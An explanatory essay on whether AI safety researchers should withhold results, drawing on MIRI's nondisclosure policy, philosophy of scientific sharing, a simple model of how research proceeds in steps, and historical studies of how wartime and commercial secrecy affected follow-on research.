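# Secrecy and open publication in AI safety research: can unpublished results be built on?

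## Publication, secrecy and the degrees between them

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Researchers usually publish their findings, as other scientists do. Some withhold results because they fear that publishing them would help others build dangerous systems sooner. Critics reply that research builds on earlier work, and that nobody can check or extend a result they cannot read.

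In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe AI, announced that it would keep most of its future results inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. Its executive director, Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Alex Turner was then planning a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own effects on the world, a subject close to MIRI's. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which brought the announcement to the forum LessWrong, he wrote that it "sure would be frustrating" to end up duplicating insights MIRI already had, but that he understood the reasons and thought the policy might do some good. Soares conceded that the policy had a real drawback, because it would hurt collaboration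 with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and he invited them to get in touch or consider joining the staff.

### Safety, alignment and capabilities

Definitions of AI safety vary. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and defined it broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A 2016 survey used a narrower definition, which covered only research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at making systems more capable. The difference matters for publication because a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably is safety research under the broad definition, but it also makes a better product.

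Alignment research, a large part of the field, is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of it is mathematics, which was MIRI's speciality, and some is experiments on working models. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems more powerful, for example by finding a better learning algorithm. Someone who learns how a system acquires goals may also learn something about how to build a stronger one. Soares described the two kinds of work as "close enough neighbors" that many alignment insights could turn out to matter for capabilities. When a safety result helps capabilities research, the effect is called capability spillover.

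### Degrees of disclosure

A researcher can publish a result in full, withhold it, or choose something in between. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, split the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Researchers can decide each of these separately, so the degrees of disclosure do not follow a strict order, and a single piece of research can fall under several of them.

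Full or open publication makes a result available to anyone, with enough detail to check and extend it. Turner did this with his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which he posted online. In it he formalises the problem of side effects, proposes a method for building AI agents that avoid them, and tests the method in simple grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Readers who doubt the method can check its definitions for mistakes.

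A paper published without its method or code reports a finding but leaves out some of what another laboratory would need to reproduce it. This is common in machine learning. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few researchers always publish a system that others can run, and that many omit the models, data or source code needed for straightforward replication. The motive can be innocent. Zhang and colleagues published their survey questions and detailed breakdowns of the replies, but withheld the individual answers because they had promised respondents privacy and the group was small enough for readers to work out who had said what.

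Delayed publication releases a result after an interval, normally so that someone can repair a weakness first. This has long been the practice in computer security, where flaws become public after an embargo. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the practice as a compromise between two camps. One believes that publicising a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. The other believes that people can protect themselves only from flaws they know about, and that publicity pushes vendors to fix them.

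A team at Microsoft followed a similar course in biology. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools for protein design could redesign toxic proteins so that they kept their structure but got past the software that screens for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, a fix went out to DNA synthesis companies around the world, and the paper, which covers both the weakness and the fix, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

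Even then, the team kept some of the data and methods for restricted sharing, which means giving a result only to chosen people or organisations. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team sorted data and code into tiers by hazard and entrusted a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, with managing access. Researchers who want access state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.

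A researcher can also announce a result but withhold its content. Soares did this in the post that introduced MIRI's policy. He said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, an open question from MIRI's published research agenda, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but gave readers no way to check the claim in the meantime.

In March 2026, Babbush and Neven of Google's quantum computing group announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits in earlier estimates. They withheld the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that would carry out the attack. The group instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify a claim without learning the details behind it. Other researchers could therefore check the result,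 but the proof gave them nothing to build on.

An announcement still gives something away. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, points out that merely knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He had discovered the improvement behind Google's circuits, and a researcher in France published circuits of similar cost two months after the announcement. (Google's earlier papers had also contained the key ideas, so the announcement cannot take all the credit.)

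When researchers say nothing about a result, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask for, so good examples of complete silence are hard to find. MIRI's work after 2018 comes close. Soares named some broad themes, such as a search for new foundations for optimisation, and said that his colleagues wrote much of their code in Haskell, but he declined to share technical details. The silence did not cover the whole organisation. A commenter in the 2021 forum thread *discussion with eliezer yudkowsky on agi interventions*, recalling MIRI's newsletters as an outsider, described one group there that published nearly everything and another that worked on undisclosed projects.

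### Results and weights

Public arguments about openness in AI are often about whether a developer should release a model's weights, rather than about papers. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and modify the model without knowing how its developer made it. Someone who has only the paper can learn the method but has to pay for the training.

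OpenAI presented GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It released the paper and a smaller version of the model at once but withheld the full model for about eight months, citing the danger of malicious use. Whittlestone and Ovadya record that many prominent researchers objected, including Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to generate hype.

Turner's complaint about MIRI concerned its researchers' results, which he could not have learned by downloading a model. The possible harm also differs, since releasing weights gives other people an existing system, while publishing a result may help them build a new one.

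### Four reasons for not publishing

The reason safety researchers give most prominently for withholding a finding is that they consider it an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads. In its charter, OpenAI already expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", a line quoted in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*.

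Commercial advantage is a simpler motive for secrecy, because a company that publishes a technique gives it to its rivals. Academics have a similar motive, but they compete for credit. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) describes a scientist who has finished one stage of a project and can either publish it or say nothing and start on the next stage ahead of everyone else. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published their theoretical idea for the laser and then lost the race to build a working one, which Heesen attributes at least partly to the publication spurring on other teams.

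Writing up a finding so that outsiders can follow it may also take months, even if its discoverer already understands it well. Soares thought MIRI would reach the important insights faster if its researchers spent their time on research instead of exposition, and he said he was not putting much time into papers himself.

Researchers may keep work private because they fear that publishing it would cause harm, or because they want to think without an audience. The two reasons are easy to confuse. On the second, Soares reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew that nobody outside the room would hear about it, and that people underestimate how much attention they give to how their work will look to others.

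Outsiders may be unable to tell these reasons apart, as with Gidney's circuits. He found his improvement about a year before he wrote about it in June 2026. At first he left it unpublished because he moves between projects and can take months to get around to a paper. Later he held it back because he met objections that publication might help attackers more than defenders. Outsiders could not see this change, since there was no paper in either case. Someone who had heard a rumour of the result could equally have guessed that Google, which builds quantum processors, was protecting a trade secret, or that Gidney wanted to develop the idea in peace.

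The reason for withholding a result still matters because it determines what would lead to publication. If the author is short of time, rough notes may be enough. Donald Hobson, another commenter under Bensinger's post, suggested that MIRI publish rough notes on ideas it was confident were safe, since "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated", including students who might later join the field. A researcher who wants quiet can publish once the thinking is done. Someone with a commercial motive has reason to withhold a result until the lead is no longer worth money. Fear of harm is a reason to withhold it for as long as the hazard lasts, which could be indefinitely.

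The stated reason for secrecy may not be the real one. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. An organization can also have several reasons at once. Soares gave three of the four in a single post (all except commercial advantage), so persuading him that MIRI's results were harmless would not necessarily have changed the policy.

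### The norm of open science

In science, the person who withholds a finding is the one expected to justify it. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, used the name "communism" for the moral norm among scientists that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition and esteem. Heesen, summarising later surveys, reports that over 90% of scientists recognise the norm and that most of them consistently follow it. One of those surveys, Macfarlane and Cheng's *Communism, universalism and disinterestedness* (2008), found strong support among academics for sharing results and teaching materials. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist*, go further and argue that sharing is what separates science from commercial research.

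Philosophers disagree about why scientists follow the norm of sharing results. Michael Strevens argues that the norm works like a contract, because each scientist would do better by withholding a result until it had yielded every possible publication, but all of them are better off if everyone shares. Heesen answers that credit goes to whoever publishes first and that large discoveries can usually be divided into smaller ones. A scientist who hides a finished stage risks losing credit for it to a rival, so in Heesen's game-theoretic model self-interest often favours publishing. Both explanations assume that people are competing for academic credit, so they apply less well to an organisation like MIRI, which was funded by donations. Soares did expect secrecy to make fundraising harder, but he wrote that the policy had become workable partly because MIRI was less short of money.

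AI researchers have embraced the norm of open publication. They routinely post papers first on arXiv, a free repository without peer review, and many protested when *Nature Machine Intelligence* was about to launch as a subscription journal. Axios therefore treated MIRI's decision as news, and described the institute as the first group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data on the consequences.

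In September and October 2019, when the dispute over GPT-2 was still recent, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent rated three parts of a research project, drawn at random from seven, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said it must be shared every time, compared with only 22% of those asked about the trained model. Respondents thought that authors should be encouraged, but not obliged, to share code and training data, so what they would require authors to share would often not have been enough for a replication. The answers of academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

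Fifty-nine percent of respondents also agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications before it is published. Support was higher among respondents who knew AI safety research well or who wanted the field to give it more priority.

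## The argument that unpublished results cannot be built on

Critics of secrecy in AI safety rest their case on four premises, though they rarely list them:

1. The problem is too large for one group to solve.
2. Researchers can build only on results they can read.
3. Nobody outside a group can read the results it withholds.
4. Nothing else, such as another group finding the same result, makes up for the loss.

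If all four premises are true, withholding results slows the whole field. To conclude that researchers should publish, a critic needs the further premise that this delay does more harm than publication would. A researcher who expects publication to hasten a catastrophe can accept all four premises and still withhold results.

A comment under the forum post *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* proposes measuring both the loss and the harm in time. A release may bring forward both the day when someone solves alignment and the day when someone builds a catastrophic system, so the comment suggests estimating which day it moves more. The commenter adds that people rarely make such estimates and instead go by "vibes".

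The argument came up in nearly this form in a 2021 forum exchange. One participant suggested that it could make sense to hide an approach that solved only part of the alignment problem, in case powerful organisations mistook it for a complete solution. An alignment researcher replied that anyone who withholds partial solutions is "staking everything on being able to produce a complete solution by yourself", without collaborators or outside critics. The researcher allowed for two exceptions. One was a gathering of the brightest minds on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which no AI safety organisation was anywhere near. The other was the endgame, when a group might be close enough to a full solution to finish it alone.

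The first participant agreed with most of this and thought that sharing was usually best, but that it might make sense to share some information with only 5 or 20 readers at first. They found it implausible that they would ever make tangible progress and share it with no one. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how many people should see a result and how soon.

In another forum discussion, an alignment theorist objected to colleagues relying on obscurity to keep their work out of the wrong hands. The theorist did not expect to solve alignment alone, and so wrote that "other people need to build on my work". The same comment added that whoever eventually builds a powerful AI system has to know about the work to use it, and that a field that keeps its results obscure will find it harder to recruit talented people, because they want fame and status.

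### Progress, criticism and fairness

People may object that secrecy slows progress, limits criticism or is unfair. The four premises support only the first objection, that a group that could have taken the next step does not take it, or spends a year rediscovering the previous one.

Even a group that could do all the work itself loses something without outside criticism, because it can make a mistake that none of its members notice and then build on it. In a hypothetical project with 12 steps, each with a 10% chance of containing an error its authors cannot see, the chance that all 12 are sound is about 28%. If outside readers catch half of the errors in time for the authors to fix them, that chance rises to about 54%. When Soares announced that he had solved the original tiling agents problem but gave no proof, outsiders lost the chance to extend the solution or to tell him if it was wrong.

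Secrecy also hides failures, which researchers rarely publish anyway. Beren (2023) warns in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that apparent gaps in a research field are often "dead-zones of failed PhD projects", where people tried the obvious idea, found it didn't work, and moved on without publishing. The apparent lack of earlier tests is therefore poor evidence that a simple idea is new. A researcher who withholds a result as too dangerous to publish may be guarding an idea that several students have already tried and dropped. The quickest way to find out is to show the idea to people who might recognise it.

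The complaint about fairness is that someone who has relied on other people's published work owes publication in return. Unlike the other two complaints, it doesn't require any harm to the field. MIRI's researchers learned their mathematics from books and journals that other people chose to publish, so on this view they would owe the field their results even if nobody ever used them.

### A problem with twelve steps

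How much secrecy slows research depends on the structure of the problem. Suppose, for example, that four equally good groups are working on a problem with 12 steps that have to be done in order. Each group takes one year per step on average, but the time varies randomly.

Heesen makes a similar assumption in his model of scientific competition, where the time a scientist needs for each stage follows an exponential distribution. If the average is one year, the chance that a group is still stuck on a step after t years is e^(−t). Under this distribution, a group that has spent six months on a step is no closer to finishing than one that has just started. This suits problems where researchers are waiting for the right idea. Heesen also cites some empirical support, from studies in which the output of inventors, mathematical logicians and physicists fits the corresponding pattern quite well.

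If the groups publish each step as soon as they solve it, all four always work on the same step and move on when the first group finishes. Together they find solutions at four times the rate of one group, so each step takes three months on average and the whole problem takes three years.

If nobody publishes, each group has to take all 12 steps. This takes a group 12 years on average, with a standard deviation of about three and a half years. The fastest group solves the problem in about 8.65 years on average. Most of the extra time is spent on duplicated work. Secretive groups have put in a total of nearly 35 group-years by the time one of them succeeds, compared with 12 for groups that publish.

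In a mixed case, three groups publish everything while the fourth reads their work but releases nothing until it has solved the whole problem. The expected time to a solution rises from 3 years to about 3.8, but the fourth group benefits because its chance of finishing first rises from one in four to one in three.

| Arrangement | Expected time to a solution |
|---|---|
| Four groups publish every step | 3 years |
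| Three publish, the fourth only reads | about 3.8 years |
| Four groups publish nothing | about 8.65 years |
| One group works alone | 12 years |

These figures leave out the time it takes to publish. Soares complained that exposition takes time away from research. In the example, though, secrecy would be faster only if writing and reading delayed all four groups by more than five and a half months at every step. Rough notes would take far less time than that, but a polished paper might not if the ideas are unfamiliar and the authors have to invent the vocabulary.

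The result depends much more on the assumption of randomness. If every step takes exactly one year and nobody can divide it up, all four groups finish each step on the same day, and the problem takes 12 years whether they share or not. Sharing helped in the random case because the groups finished steps at different times, and publication let all of them move on as soon as the first one finished.

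The more cautious participant in the 2021 exchange also argued that someone who expects AI to turn out badly by default should want more variance, in the hope of a "miracle". The participant only guessed that sharing alignment work would raise the rate of miracles more than it would help capabilities, but the argument does imply that sharing is most valuable where breakthroughs are least predictable.

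Luck isn't the only thing that makes sharing pay. If the 12 pieces of work can be done in any order, and each takes exactly a year, four groups that publish can take three pieces each and finish in 3 years. Four groups that keep their results to themselves would each have to do all 12 pieces, and would need 12 years. (They also have to tell each other what they are working on, or they may all start with the same piece.)

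The example assumes that all four groups are on the same path, so that each group's fifth step is the same. Some people in alignment doubt that their field works like this. They think leading researchers do not "stack", because each new one with a strong intuition sets off in a new direction and does little to speed up the others. In the extreme case, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, and adding more leaders would not bring the solution any closer. If they are right, a published result is of little use to the other leaders.

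The same view allows for a longer-term benefit from publishing. The first generation of researchers may be unable to see the approaches that work, because the necessary intuitions come from growing up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. Students can only grow up with attempts that somebody wrote down. So even a field whose leaders ignore one another could have a strong reason to publish, although the benefit might come decades later, which would be too late if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

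The argument from lost progress is therefore strong where progress depends on unpredictable insights or where the work can be divided, provided that one group can use another's results. It is weak where the work has to proceed at a fixed pace, as in a study that must wait for its subjects to grow old, or where each group has its own theory and vocabulary. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Laboratories can easily divide experiments on a widely available model among themselves, but a search for new foundations, which is how Soares described part of MIRI's programme, may not be divisible at all in its early years.

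### Could one gifted group be enough?

The first premise is that the problem is too large for one group, and defenders of secrecy can deny it. In a forum discussion of Beren's essay, one commenter argued that solving alignment is more like completing a single engineering project than building up a field of research, because it requires only the useful facts and not everything there is to know about the subject. The commenter pointed out that small teams do finish large projects, including compilers and game engines.

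The comparison with compilers is weaker than it seems, because alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. People who write a compiler today know what a compiler is, can test whether theirs works, and can draw on decades of published work on compilers. A small team might well finish the job of alignment once it is an engineering project, but it is unclear who would turn it into one.

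Another commenter in the same debate, writing under *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, thought that a relatively small group could create the paradigm a new field first needs, meaning a shared framework for what the problems are and how to attack them. In this view, the group follows intuitions that are hard to put into words, which may take unusual talent. Once the paradigm exists, other people can apply it in many independent directions at once.

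If this account is correct, a small group can keep its work secret while it looks for a paradigm and deprive the field of little, but once it has found one, its secrecy delays everyone who could have been applying the result. A group may also misjudge which stage it has reached. The theorist who wanted other people to build on their work believed that their research already had a solid paradigm, with many open problems and a need for people to work on them. The theorist thought the number needed was closer to 10 than to 1,000, but that the open problems might keep multiplying, as they often do in mathematics, and that a better-known field would be more likely to attract the best 10 people.

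Beren thinks the culture of AI safety relies too heavily on a "great man" theory of progress, in which a single genius solves the problem and everyone else contributes comparatively little. He accepts that individuals differ greatly in ability, but denies that scientific fields develop this way.

A group that intends to work without the rest of the field needs enough people, and safety organisations have been small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and roughly 300 times as many people working on capabilities. According to the post, there was "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day". OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which works on methods that would still function for systems more capable than people, had about seven members.

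These are old figures, and the 2021 remark about the Manhattan Project is older still. Both also concern people who work on safety. A large AI company is much more likely to be self-sufficient, because it has money, computing power and the models themselves. For a company like that, the first premise is at least open to doubt. The critics' safer argument is that secrecy loses outside criticism, since a large staff can share a blind spot as easily as a small one.

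### A small circle of readers

Restricted sharing is a more serious challenge to the argument, because it requires neither a genius nor an enormous budget. According to the third premise, nobody outside the group can read a withheld result. But the participant who spoke of 5 or 20 readers was describing a result available only to the most useful people.

The 12-step example strongly supports this objection. When groups share every step, the expected time is 12 years divided by the number of groups. Going from one group to four saves nine years, but going from four to twelve saves only two more, and a thirteenth group would save about a month. If the author of a result can pick out the few groups most likely to use it, sharing it with only those groups gets most of the benefit of publication while keeping it away from most of the people who might misuse it.

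That condition is hard to meet. The example assumes that all groups are equally good and that any of them can take any step, so it doesn't matter which four see the result. In real research, the next step may require someone from a neighbouring subject whom the author has never met, or a student who has not entered the field yet. Publishing spares the author from having to guess who these people are. An author who restricts sharing may guess wrong and never find out, because the people left out don't know there was anything to read.

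Sharing results only within a small circle also helps criticism less than it helps progress. Twenty attentive readers will probably find more mistakes than the average published paper's readers do, since many papers get hardly any attention. But an author who chooses readers for their trustworthiness will tend to choose people who share the author's view of the dangers, and often of the technical problem too. Such readers can find errors in a proof but are less likely to object that it addresses the wrong problem.

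*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a forum post by a user called porby, reports that informal networks already share some private research, for instance by passing documents around, but are difficult to enlarge safely because each new reader might leak the result. The post cites the policy of Conjecture, an AI company that does alignment research, as an attempt to manage risky information. Because of capability spillover, Conjecture assumed that some employees would work on hazardous projects. porby considers such policies useful but notes that they mainly contain information, whereas researchers also need help coordinating private work.

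A later forum proposal would have given outside researchers access to a laboratory's unpublished knowledge without making them employees. They would have signed non-disclosure and non-compete agreements to join a private research space run by one laboratory or several together. The proposal included two doubts about the idea. Few academics and doctoral students would join, because they want to publish, and independent researchers are a much smaller pool. The extra work these researchers did also might not be worth the extra risk of leaks. Since most academics need publications for their careers, such a group is likely to stay small even if its founders want it to grow.

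Restricted sharing also exposes a flaw in the wording of the second premise. Researchers can build on things they have never read, such as a remark at a conference or what a new colleague remembers from an old job. Sometimes just knowing that a solution exists is enough, as Gidney pointed out about the quantum circuits. A better premise would be that researchers can build only on what reaches them in enough detail to use. This weaker premise still supports most of the argument, since hearing gossip about a better private model does not let anyone run experiments on it. The commenter who proposed measuring everything in time observed that much alignment research uses models with openly available weights, and so builds on the public state of the art rather than the private one, "which is probably far more advanced".

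### Rediscovery and unread papers

Scientists often work on the same problem without knowing of one another, so someone else may find a withheld result anyway. This counts against the fourth premise, that nothing replaces such a result.

The secretive version of the 12-step example already includes rediscovery. Each group finds every result it needs without the others' help, and the problem still takes almost three times as long. Rediscovering a result doesn't recover the time lost to secrecy, unless the second discoverer was about to succeed anyway. Heesen adds that duplicated work is wasteful in a way that replication is not. When one laboratory publishes a finding and another repeats it, everyone can be more confident that it is true. If two laboratories make the same finding in secret, neither learns that the other agrees, so the duplication makes no one more confident.

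Defenders of secrecy can't rely much on the argument that others will rediscover withheld results. If others will find a result within months, withholding it does little harm to the field, but it also protects the world for only those months. Withholding a result that nobody else would find for ten years offers much more protection but also does more harm to the field. The delays to safety work and dangerous work needn't be equal, since different people may be looking for each. Still, anyone who says secrecy is harmless because results will be rediscovered has to explain what secrecy would then achieve.

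Another objection is that most published work goes unused. One alignment theorist has defended a "nobody cares" model of research, in which the median paper gets almost no citations except its author's own, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. The theorist compared an unpublished idea to an unfinished software library. If a library is 95% complete, people who need its functions will probably start from scratch, and few people will use even a complete one unless it comes with an impressive demonstration. The theorist guessed that publishing every insight behind an advance, but no demonstration, would cut perhaps 20% from the time it takes a stranger to put the advance into practice.

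This is a fair warning against assuming that publication guarantees follow-on research. In the 12-step example, each group reads and understands every result on the day it appears, and no real field comes close to that. If the groups overlooked half of one another's papers, sharing would save much less.

But a field gains from publication mostly through the few results that turn out to matter, not through the median paper, and authors are poor at predicting which results those will be. Someone who runs into the same difficulty five years later can search for an obscure paper and find it, but no search will turn up a withheld result. The theorist behind the "nobody cares" model agreed that people who know which questions to ask will find obscure work, and thought that alignment researchers would know what to look for while most machine-learning researchers would not. Others replied that the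 pioneers of new AI systems would know as well, and the theorist largely conceded this.

The same theorist also expected parts of alignment to depend on many people doing incremental research, for example on interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal components of a trained model represent. Five hundred people can divide up the work of linking a large number of concepts to the places where a model represents them, but the tools for doing so have to become well known. The theory behind the tools may need only a handful of readers, and sending it to them could achieve nearly as much as publishing it.

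### Do readers owe publication in return?

These objections don't address the complaint about fairness, which would apply even if secrecy didn't slow the field down. Whether someone who learns from published work is obliged to publish in return depends partly on why scientists publish.

*Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens 2017) compares the norm of sharing to a contract, based on a model in which research programmes compete for the same discovery. Strevens considers how likely each programme is to succeed first, assuming all of them would eventually succeed. If sharing information speeds up the competitors in the same way, these chances don't change, but the chance that somebody makes the discovery rises, so all of them gain.

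The 12 steps illustrate both this benefit and the temptation to withhold results. If all four groups publish, the first one finishes more than five years sooner than if none does, and each group's chance of finishing first is one in four either way. If one group reads the others' results without publishing its own, its chance rises to one in three and the others' chances fall to about 22% each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because every group is better off if all cooperate but each does better still by defecting. According to Strevens, the norm of sharing exists to solve this dilemma. A group that uses the others' results and keeps its own secret is then a free rider, and the others have reason to complain.

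Heesen's explanation, that self-interest already favours publishing, gives MIRI's researchers much less reason to publish in return. His result holds if the credit for each stage of a project is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier stages earn relatively more. In that case, the people whose papers MIRI's researchers read were rewarded at the time with reputation and jobs. A reader owes them a citation. Publishing something in return would be generous, but they did not publish on the understanding that this reader would publish too.

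Which explanation applies depends on which stage of the work is rewarded. In AI development the condition in Heesen's model probably fails, because most of the money goes to whoever completes the last stage and has something to sell. Self-interest then favours keeping the earlier stages secret, and openness depends on an agreement or a norm. Strevens's model is also weak here, because its result doesn't hold if the exchange helps one competitor more than another. Pure safety results might be an exception. If they make a system safer without making it stronger, sharing them barely changes anyone's position in the race, so rivals could agree to exchange safety research while keeping their other work secret.

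Heesen's view that unshared work is not really science is a claim about what to call the work. A secretive organisation can accept that its work is not science and continue it, as a company's engineers do. The claim does not establish whether the organisation owes anything to others.

Even if Strevens is right that the debt is real, danger can override it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend should not return them if the friend has since gone mad, and hardly anyone disagrees. A researcher who has good reason to think that a result would help someone cause a disaster has at least as strong an excuse for not publishing it. The members of the scientific community, to whom the debt is owed, would also be among the victims, so if they wrote Strevens's contract, they would presumably include an exception for results that could kill them.

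They would also want to know who decides when the exception applies. Any group that wants to read without publishing can say that its results are dangerous, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the results. Letting each group decide for itself would bring back the free riding that the contract was meant to prevent. Strevens prefers a simple rule of sharing everything, partly because more complicated contracts are harder to run. A workable exception would probably need someone outside the group to see the result and confirm that it is dangerous.

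Danger may also postpone an obligation without cancelling it. The man in Plato's example still has his friend's weapons and should give them back if the friend recovers. A group that withholds a result because it is dangerous could still publish the harmless parts, report which approaches failed, and release the rest once the danger has passed. It could also show the result privately to the people whose work it used. Soares's invitation to interested outsiders met the obligation in this limited way, though MIRI chose who would receive it.

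## What happens to later research when results are kept back

Critics of secrecy assume that researchers can't build on a result they can't access. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much secrecy reduces later research. If researchers usually find a substitute or work out the result themselves, secrecy may do a field very little harm.

Comparing withheld results with published ones doesn't settle how withholding affects later research, because people choose what to withhold. A company may guard its most valuable findings, which other researchers would have used more than most. Researchers also leave failures unpublished, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Economists have therefore looked for episodes in which similar results became easier or harder to use for reasons unrelated to their quality. Outsiders could not read the results in two of the five studies below,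 and could read them but had trouble using them in the other three.

### Journals that didn't arrive and patents nobody could read

When the First World War broke out in 1914, scientists in Britain and France lost touch with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived very late, and international conferences were cancelled or took place with only one side present. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this split to measure how much scientists depend on reading each other's work. They collected the papers that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930, and compiled lists of the world's university scientists.

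After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Most scientists had probably just not seen this research. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of spite, citations to the enemy's pre-war research would also have fallen disproportionately, but they didn't.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on research by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign work with those who had relied on work from their own country. After 1914, the number of papers by American biochemists, who were in the first group, fell by about 30% relative to the number by American biologists, who were in the second. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

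The main weakness is that the war did much more than delay journals. The economists checked 6,500 obituaries and found that the affected scientists had not died in greater numbers. The result also held when they left out chemists, who were the most involved in weapons work, and when they allowed for changes specific to each field within each camp. But the war also cut off visits and conferences, so it isn't certain that unread papers account for the whole 30%.

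The loss was uneven. Dependence on the top 1% of foreign research reduced scientists' output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3%, and the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much in absolute terms as that of the rest. Withholding one of the best results therefore probably harms a field far more than withholding an ordinary one, and the harm falls mostly on the people most able to extend that result.

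The US Patent Office imposed stricter, deliberate secrecy during the Second World War. It could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and those who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once, and most of those it kept were on nuclear energy.

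Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this common end date. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed those filed in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary patents of the same year and type to test whether the gap in later citations depended on how long secrecy lasted. This avoids the problem that the office picked important inventions to keep secret, as long as its standards did not change during the war, and Gross found little sign that they did.

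Across the whole sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited an invention. A difference appeared only among inventors without a contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran wartime military research. Among their secret patents, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940.

An effect that shows up in one part of a sample and not in the whole deserves some suspicion. But Gross found no such pattern when firms cited their own patents, which makes sense because an order did not hide an invention from its owner. He also got similar results by tracing new words from patent titles. And there is a plausible reason why contractors escaped the effect: they could ask for permission to show a secret invention to other military suppliers. If that is the explanation, restricted sharing preserved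 much of the follow-on research. (Contractors also had the government as a customer, which might have been enough on its own.)

The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later patents cited inventions about equally whether their secrecy had been long or short. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work, because inventors did eventually build on the secret inventions but started late. Secrecy also seems to have driven some inventors away. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in that field afterwards, until at least 1960.

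Patent citations are only a rough measure of follow-on invention. The Patent Office did not print them until February 1947, so follow-on patents from the war years are missing from the record. In addition, patent examiners rather than inventors supplied most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

### Results that people could read but not easily use

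The other three studies are from biology. In the best known, the restriction was mild. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but attached conditions. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, drug companies paid millions of dollars a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The conditions on a gene lapsed once the public project had sequenced it too, and everyone knew this would happen to all of Celera's genes by 2003.

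Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with 2,851 others first sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, and an average of 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

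These raw gaps exaggerate the harm, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance and left less promising ones for Celera. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. This reduces the gap in publications to about 15% of the average for all genes, and the gap in diagnostic tests to about 23%. Across all her measures and tests, she puts the loss at 20 to 30%.

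A further test compared Celera genes that the public project freed in 2002 (1,047 genes) with those it freed in 2003 (635 genes). The earlier publication record did not predict which genes would be freed later. Research on the second group increased once it was free, but knowledge of what these genes do lagged behind knowledge of the first group for the rest of the decade. The figures are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction.

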